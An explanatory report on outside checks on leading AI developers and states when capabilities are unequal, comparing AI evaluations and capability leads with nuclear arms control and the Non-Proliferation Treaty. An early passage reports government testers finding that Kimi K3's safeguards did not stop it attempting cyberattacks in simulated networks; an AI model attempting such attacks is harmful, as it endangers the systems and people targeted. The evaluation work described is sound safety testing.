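# Outside checks on leading AI developers and states when capabilities are unequal

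## What outside checks are and why a capability lead matters

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Their work matters to outsiders because the systems can fail, criminals can misuse them, and a state whose companies pull far ahead may gain power over other states. An outside check is an outsider's power to see, test, limit or stop what a developer or state does with AI. States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons from 1945, when only the United States had them, and many proposals for checks on AI borrow from the treaties and inspections that followed. In both fields, checks depend heavily on whether the leader will give outsiders access and what it wants in return.

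### Kinds of check

Disclosure is the most limited kind of outside check. The developer hands over test results, safety plans or accident reports, and outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

In outside testing, the outsider runs the model. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 four days after the findings came out, and neither body had the power to stop the release. What testers learn also depends on their access. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two bodies could run only some of their evaluations. By contrast, they tested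 the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers do not have.

An auditor examines the organisation behind the model, reading its records, reviewing its security and checking whether it does what it claims to do. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its models, records and staff, can test the models and audit the company at the same time.

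A regulator with the power to stop a release can keep a model from the public until its developer meets some condition. The regulator loses that power once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them.

Inspection of agreed limits is the most far-reaching outside check. The parties first agree on a ceiling, for example on warheads or on the computing power used to train a model, and inspectors then look for breaches. The parties fear a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Detecting a breakout is only part of the task. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites a 1989 US government assessment of START, a treaty to reduce American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms. The assessment treated collecting information, judging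 whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. The response window is the time a party has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive.

A check that reaches far need not include the milder ones. A minister can block a release without having tested anything.

### Consent and power

A negotiated check is one that the checked party agreed to and could have refused without consequences it couldn't withstand. An imposed check rests on law, coercion or threat, regardless of what the checked party wants. If a government tells a company to allow outside access or lose the contracts it needs to survive, the check is imposed even if the company signs an agreement.

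Power is balanced when each side could overtake or seriously harm the other if the arrangement broke down, and lopsided when only one of them could. Combining this distinction with the difference in consent gives four combinations.

| | Balanced power | Lopsided power |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated | Each side opens itself to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did near nuclear parity | One side accepts inspection in return for something it wants, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
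| Imposed | Each side holds the other back by threat, as in proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage | The stronger side forces inspectors on the weaker, as in Iraq after 1991 |

Power here includes more than AI capability. An AI company may be ahead of every government in AI and still be subject to the courts of the countries where it operates, so the European Union's AI Act is an imposed check under lopsided power, with the company as the weaker side. When the same company invites an evaluator it can dismiss, the company is the stronger side.

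The combinations are likely to fail in different ways. Near-equals who negotiate can each demand as much access as they give, and their main worry is a breakout. Terms between a strong party and a weak one will probably last only as long as they suit the strong party. Inspectors that a stronger power forces on a country may go almost anywhere, but the people they inspect have strong reasons to hide things. Where near-equals rely on threats, each has to guess what the other is doing, and a wrong guess may start a fight.

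### How to measure a lead

A capability lead is the advantage of the most capable developer or state over the next most capable. Two ways to express it are the capability gap, which is the difference between their scores on a common scale, and the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is a separate measure of how many months the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today.

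For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, gives the model 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had 157.7, so the capability gap was about 6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, which makes the raw lead five months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4 points. That widened the gap to nearly 8 points but hardly changed the raw lead.

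The catch-up time has not been measured, because no leader has stopped. Gan argues that it can be much longer than the raw lead. A follower learns from what the leader has already worked out, but as it closes in on a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level. Gan took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates for any real country. If the follower instead has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, the catch-up time in the same model drops to 4.4 months, which is less than the raw lead. China is some way from having equal computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16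 times China's.

The choice of measure affects policy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states (quoted by the researcher Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If Amodei means the raw lead, and if Gan is right about how followers learn, the companies can slow down by more than Amodei says.

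### The leads in 2026

Most estimates put the United States six to eight months ahead of China. Epoch AI found that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, based on data that end around December 2025. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a raw lead of six months. The newest figures are from the end of November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited Epoch for a lead of six to seven months. Ahmed projected that it could grow to nine because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing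 firm Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

The percentage gap between American and Chinese models' scores is a poor guide to how far apart they are in time, since the zero point of such scales is often arbitrary. Some people think the gap has nearly closed. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was less than 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but American developers had reached Kimi K2.6's level five months earlier.

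The lead also varies by field. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. But it was well behind in cyberattack. When UK AISI and CAISI had it try to break into a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models achieved that outcome on an average of 20 flaws. A government worried about hacking therefore has reason to measure a different lead from one worried about market share.

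Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, have led open-weight models, which anyone can download, by an average of four months, or 8 points. It also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four. The two figures probably differ because the best score rises in jumps, so a lead counted from one model's release date can be much shorter than the average rate implies.

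The leads are shorter among the American companies. The table below lists high-scoring models from five companies in Epoch's figures for spring 2026 and converts each model's score gap with GPT-5.5 Pro into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company and model | Score | Range of uncertainty | Behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 | – |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 | 2.3 months |
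| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 | 2.7 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 | 3.6 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | 6.6 months |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the four American companies is uncertain. Leads are also usually short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Those changes include cases where a company replaced its own leading model, so a company can stay in first place for longer than its models do.

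### The commitment problem

How fast a lead is changing can matter more than its size. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer was the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep its terms later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to the commitment problem created by large, rapid shifts in power.

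Suppose a leader and a follower divide a prize of 100 in each of five periods. The follower can fight now, losing 20 once but securing 40 in every period, for a total of 5 × 40 − 20 = 180. (Fighting stands for any action, such as sabotage or an embargo, that hurts the follower but stops the leader from pulling away.) If the follower waits, the leader grows stronger, and the follower can get only 10 in each period after the first. Even if the leader offers the whole first prize in return for waiting, the follower gets only 100 + 4 × 10 = 140, so it does better to fight.

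Both could have done better without a fight. If the follower received 38 in every period, it would end with 190 and the leader with 310. A fight leaves the leader with 300 even if it suffers no losses. The leader would gladly promise 38 per period, but once it is stronger it can cut the follower to 10 without fear of a fight, and the follower can see this from the start.

Now suppose the follower's later share falls only to 25. If it receives the whole first prize, waiting brings it 100 + 4 × 25 = 200, compared with 180 from fighting, so a deal is possible. A first payment of 80 would be just enough. Even with the whole first prize, a deal requires a later share of at least 20. If the contest lasted three periods instead of five, a later share of 10 would be enough, because waiting would bring up to 120 and fighting only 100.

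An external check can help if it protects the follower's later share. A ceiling on the leader's computing power would slow the shift, and some control over the leader's machines would let the follower punish a broken promise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. But Finke assumes that states lack this capacity and comply mainly to protect their reputations, which constrains them much less.

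A pause in AI development does not remove the problem, because two countries can freeze their models while each keeps adding chips. The visible gap stays the same, but as Gan points out, a breakout takes less time with every month of the pause.

### What inspectors learn

The transparency-security trade-off is the danger that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose the inspected party to attack or theft. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq accused United Nations inspectors of spying for the United States. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off is why arms control is rare. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns little about what they are used for. To rule out the training of a forbidden model, the inspector may need to see code, training records and the layout of the network, and could then copy the methods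 or tell an attacker where to strike. A deal needs a level of access that satisfies one side without endangering the other, and there may be no such level. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring requires but not this security risk, so it probably makes agreements look easier than they are.

### Why a leader might accept a check, or refuse one

A leader may accept outside checks because it fears accidents. It is usually the first to run a model of a given strength, so it is the first to encounter that model's faults, and outsiders may catch what its own staff miss. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was a real danger, though they might otherwise have thought the inspections expensive or an affront to their sovereignty. If that is right, a leader's willingness to accept checks depends partly on how dangerous it thinks its own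 technology is, whatever the size of its lead.

A leader may also want legitimacy. Customers, voters and allies have little reason to believe a company's own account of its safety, and they trust an outsider's account more.

A leader that expects others to catch up is in the position of the weakening side in the example above, and may prefer to lock in its advantage through an agreement while it still has one. It may also accept a check because its rivals would have to accept the same one. A limit on computing power that binds everybody slows the leader somewhat, but it also removes the threat of being overtaken.

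Secrecy is a stronger reason to refuse outside checks for whoever has the best methods to steal. Delay is another reason. The median stay in first place is seven weeks, so a company whose model is held back for a two-month review could lose the lead unless its competitors have to wait too. States can make the same argument. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

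A leader may also be confident of winning and so have little to gain from a bargain. People disagree about the effect of a larger lead. Amodei wants democracies to extend theirs as far as possible, so that they have room to slow down. Qian doubts that the lead would ever feel large enough. Qian asked people in Washington who favoured extending it how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Qian concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". On that view, the United States resists limits more because it fears China than because its lead is too short, so another few months of lead would not bring it closer to accepting them.

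## The United States and the Soviet Union: from nuclear monopoly to parity

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and afterwards to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972, when the two countries were roughly level, they agreed on limits for long-range missiles, and from 1988 each let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. Because the rivals stayed the same while the gap between them closed, their history shows how a lead affects outside checks better than most cases do. But they are only one pair of countries, and much else changed over those 40 years, including the Soviet leadership.

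### The American plan

The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of its plan, which the committee finished in March 1946.

The planners first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Their main objection, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was that developing atomic power and developing bombs involve nearly the same steps, so a country could obey the ban for years and still be most of the way to a bomb. Inspecting a single uranium enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 people, who would have to question staff as well as read instruments. The inspectors would need to know as much as the plant's operators, and the planners doubted that able scientists would want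 a policing job.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that alone would mine uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do research on explosives. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, since any such plant would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if a government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own to respond with. The seizure would be public, so they could start responding well before that government had built a bomb.

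Part of the plan rested on the mistaken hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in a material that made it unsuitable for bombs. The planners would have let countries use such fuel fairly freely. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, as did General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project.

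*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the American monopoly would end whatever happened, probably within five to twenty years. Under its plan, the United States would share some theory early and hand over its plants and weapons in later stages. If the plan collapsed halfway, the report expected the country to still be in a "favorable position". It left the order of most steps to negotiators because it held that the order would affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan worked. The American and Soviet governments then disagreed over that order.

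### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the committee and rewrote parts of the plan. His version would have returned much of the mining and refining to private industry, but his larger changes concerned punishment and the order of disarmament.

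In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the great powers could not veto. He argued that there might be little time to respond. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A long argument in the Security Council could use up much of that time. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place, and Baruch gave no date for this.

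Critics at home thought it strange to fight over the veto. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do as they liked, including going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson made a similar objection. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to concede.

The order of steps mattered more, because Baruch's plan called for an early survey of uranium, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the American bombs stayed where they were. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped after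 the survey having given up very little. A survey might also have shown American bombers where to strike. The problem predated Baruch, since Acheson and Lilienthal's planners had also made control of raw materials the authority's first job.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. According to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have given them up with no way to see what Soviet scientists were doing. Its soldiers were also leaving Europe while Soviet troops were staying. According to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, the Dutch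 delegate Eelco van Kleffens recalled that 30 countries had signed a ban on gas warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had held large stocks of gas. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated".

Both sequences faced the commitment problem, because whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow through after getting what it wanted.

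The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. The historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that Moscow looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where Gromyko could veto it, and it went no further.

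### Was the offer sincere?

Carnegie Endowment (2005) presents the plan as a real attempt to prevent an arms race and eliminate the bomb, and says it failed because Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would accept no limit on it. Zaidi and Dafoe also find every sign that the people who drafted the original version believed it could work. But the historian Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed his version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians hold the milder view that Baruch and his team thought they had offered all they safely could, and preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay dominant for decades without one. Truman's commitment is also in doubt. An article from Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes a comment that he "wasn't really on board" with a pact under which the United States would give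 up its bombs and share its secrets.

The evidence is consistent with the planners having been sincere and the negotiators who took over their work having been willing to accept failure. A plan meant only to preserve the American lead would probably not have had the United States eventually give up all its bombs. But the plan set no date for this, and the United States would have had every chance to stop before then, so it risked little by making the offer.

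The Soviet refusal is weak evidence about American sincerity, since Stalin would probably have refused better terms too. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful American diplomacy would have changed the result. They think a balance of both nuclear and conventional power is one of the few things that might have, because it would have made an even bargain easier to find.

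The Americans also disagreed about how long their lead would last. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and urged international control. Groves, who wanted American supremacy unless a treaty could reliably outlaw the bomb, usually predicted it would last 20 years. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman took his view from Groves, who controlled the secret information and could dismiss critics as ignorant. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. If Truman had believed Bush and Conant, he would have had more reason to bargain while he still held the advantage.

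### The Soviet Union catches up

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but left a very large gap. The table below gives rounded totals. The US totals come from figures the government has released, and the Soviet totals are estimates by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | How each side checked the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | Spying and air samples |
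| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | Spying and the first satellites |
| 1972 | 27,000 | 14,500 | Satellites, which SALT I protected |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | Satellites, with on-site inspection under negotiation |

Throughout the 1950s the Soviet Union, the weaker side, refused the inspections that the United States proposed. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that countries disclose their forces in stages and let others verify the figures. According to an American government chronology on the website of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the Soviet Union rejected this within weeks and again asked for a ban on atomic weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would hand over plans of its military sites and let the other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev treated it as a scheme for spying.

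For several years many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged that belief. Spy planes and then satellites showed that it was not. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the United States had nearly 200 such missiles and the Soviet Union a few dozen at most. Inspectors would have revealed this weakness and the location of the few missiles that deterred an American attack. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore hurt the Soviet Union much more than the United States, which helps explain why the Americans offered openness so easily.

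The same suspicion limited the test ban of 1963. From a distance, scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty and banned all others, which they could detect from outside.

### Forces that could survive an attack

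A secure second-strike force can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. The United States had one in the early 1960s, with missile submarines at sea that the Soviet Union could not find. The Soviet Union did not, because many of its missiles stood in the open and took hours to prepare for launch. By the early 1970s it had over a thousand missiles in hardened silos and a growing fleet of submarines, and no American president could expect to destroy them all.

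Beyond a certain number, extra weapons added much less destruction. In 1968 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, published estimates of the damage one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union. 400 warheads would kill about 30 percent of the population and destroy 76 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to 39 percent of the population, but the loss of industry only to 77 percent.

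Suppose one side has 1,000 nuclear warheads on missiles and the other finds a way to destroy half of them in a surprise attack. The victim has 500 left. If the attacker works for years and raises its success rate to 60 percent, the victim still has 400, enough to ruin the attacker in return. To win, the attacker would need to destroy nearly all the warheads before launch or shoot down those that remained. A good enough missile defence would therefore have made a lead decisive again, so the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which held each country to two small missile-defence sites, mattered as much as the limits on missiles.

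Secure forces made bargaining easier for both sides. The weaker side had less to fear from the stronger side's growth, which could no longer leave it defenceless. Verification could also be less exact. If a country secretly built 50 missiles, its rival would have time to find them and respond, whereas 50 hidden bombs in 1946 would have changed the balance of power.

The competition continued even after both countries had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. The Soviet stockpile nearly tripled between 1972 and 1986, and both countries kept looking for ways to strike first. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against applying the argument to AI. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can strike back, and they see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. If they are right, an AI developer or state a few months behind may have no equivalent of a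 submarine that can retaliate after an attack, and so less reason to tolerate the gap.

### SALT I and multiple warheads

In May 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, the result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Besides the treaty on missile defence, it included a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The United States kept 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and the Soviet Union could also have more missiles on submarines. The Americans accepted the lower numbers because they had more long-range bombers and more than twice as many long-range warheads, so parity was only approximate. Neither country admitted inspectors, so both checked compliance with satellites, which could count silos and submarines, and each promised not to interfere with the other's.

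The freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Since 1970, the United States had been deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs). The Soviet Union had not yet tested one.

Each side proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles that suited it. In 1970 the Americans offered to prohibit testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. Since they had already run their main tests, this would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviet Union offered to prohibit production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let its engineers catch up, and it refused to let inspectors check the factories. Satellites could not replace inspectors, because they could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The American government was also reluctant to give up its advantage. Multiple warheads were a cheap way to cover more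 targets, and planners wanted them in case the Soviet Union built large missile defences.

The advantage lasted about five years. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, on much larger missiles. By the 1980s it had 308 of the missiles NATO called the SS-18, each with up to ten warheads. Those missiles alone carried enough warheads to aim nearly three at every American silo.

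Multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only half of the other's missiles. With ten warheads on each missile, it can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

The United States never lost its ability to strike back, because its submarines remained out of Soviet reach. But it spent years and a great deal of money on a new missile and on schemes to protect it. By 1990 each country had more than 10,000 long-range warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The Americans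 would probably have done better to trade away their lead in multiple warheads in 1970, though a deal would have needed inspectors whom the Soviet Union was not ready to admit.

### Inspectors arrive, and leave

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, the Americans could use X-rays to distinguish a permitted long-range missile from a banned one with a similar first stage.

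Parity had existed for about 15 years by then, so it cannot by itself explain why Moscow agreed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and was far less attached to secrecy than Stalin had been. American openness also had limits. The United States had asked for short-notice inspections at any suspect site, but when Soviet negotiators showed they might agree, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites and factories and dropped the demand.

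START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, addressed the problem that SALT had left. It allowed each country 6,000 long-range warheads under agreed counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data from missile tests, and inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts could first cover the warheads to hide their design, so the inspectors learned the number they needed and little else. This is about as close as any agreement has come to solving the transparency-security trade-off.

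The 2010 New START treaty lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but without inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reported that spring that no successor was in sight, and noted that the two largest nuclear arsenals had no formal monitoring for the first time in decades.

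They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. In their view, such agreements need trust between rivals at a time when both are highly vulnerable. The United States and Russia were about as vulnerable to each other in 2026 as in 1991, so by their reasoning, what was missing was trust. China had also complicated negotiations. The United States wanted China in any new agreement, but China had a much smaller, though growing, arsenal and declined, as the Soviet Union had done when it was behind.

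### Does equality produce strong verification?

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how strong the checks in such agreements are. It takes 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database and scores each from 0 to 100, based on six variables. The number of ways to check compliance and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover have weights of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for monitoring by satellite and similar means count for less.

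START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. The treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors, scores 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The researchers attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and power to demand strict checks from each other.

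The Iran deal fits this pattern badly. It was between Iran and six much stronger powers, and only Iran had to accept inspectors, yet it scores within five points of the INF Treaty. The three agreements above it all come from one pair of countries, so the effect of equality cannot be separated from the effects of anything else about that pair, such as having only two parties or having large weapons that inspectors can count. The two countries were equal in that each could destroy the other, but Russia's economy was about a tenth the size of America's when they signed New START.

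SALT I also counts against the idea that equality leads to inspection, since the two sides were roughly equal in 1972 and the agreement provided for no inspectors. Equality probably helps because each side can demand something in return for access, but a government must still want the exchange.

The scores call for some caution because the team produced them during a two-day research event and chose the weights by judgement. Its online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The scores also measure what an agreement provides for, which can differ from what inspectors get to see. New START, for example, ranks second, although no inspector visited a base under it in its last five years.

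## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: sharing technology in exchange for restraint

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union would not open their weapons sites to each other, but they agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, put that into law. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors. In return, they were to receive civilian nuclear technology, and the countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate giving them up.

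### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Under these safeguards, the country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors measure the material to see whether any is missing.

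The IAEA can detect a breach but cannot punish it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

In exchange, all members promise to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. They also promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for this and provides no inspectors to check it. A member can leave on three months' notice if it declares that its supreme interests are at stake.

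*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) reports that by the end of 1966 the superpowers had agreed only on a ban on passing nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Those countries, including some American allies, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers needed their signatures because several of them were on a 1958 American intelligence list of countries that could build a bomb within ten years. In the negotiations that followed, the superpowers made promises on civilian technology and disarmament that they had not originally planned.

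The scholar Dane Swango denies that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that signed, and that it was willing to help some that had not. Stafford and Trager reply that the treaty could not have won over the have-nots without the promise of technology, whatever the American government intended.

### The American offer of 1967

Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community also feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn trade secrets, while American competitors faced no inspectors. By late 1967 these fears had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the history in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

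On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States would not ask any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He offered to open all US nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance". According to a newspaper report on Papers Past, the offer covered more than 80 reactors. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Japan and West Germany both stressed publicly how much the offers mattered to them, and later joined the treaty.

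The agreement that carried out Johnson's offer took effect 13 years after his speech. Under it, the United States decides which sites are eligible for inspection, can take a site off the list if it becomes involved in military work, and can move nuclear material from a listed site to one closed to inspectors. The IAEA chooses which of the listed sites to inspect. In early 1981 it chose two power reactors and a fuel plant for full inspection, out of more than 200 listed sites. For most of the 1980s it switched to different sites about every two years.

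Cost was one reason for inspecting so few sites in the United States and Britain. The two countries had as many eligible sites as all the non-nuclear countries put together, so inspecting them all would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that inspectors concentrate on plants that were technically advanced or commercially sensitive, where an exemption from inspection would have given the Americans and British the biggest advantage.

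Inspectors in the United States also had little to find, because the country was allowed to make bombs. In Japan, missing plutonium could mean a secret bomb and a breach of the treaty. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) puts the value of inspecting one more site in a nuclear-weapon state at close to zero in most cases. Inspecting every civilian site would be more useful, because it could show that no civilian material was going into weapons. But Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all the nuclear material in eight nuclear-armed countries would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA was then using for its existing work.

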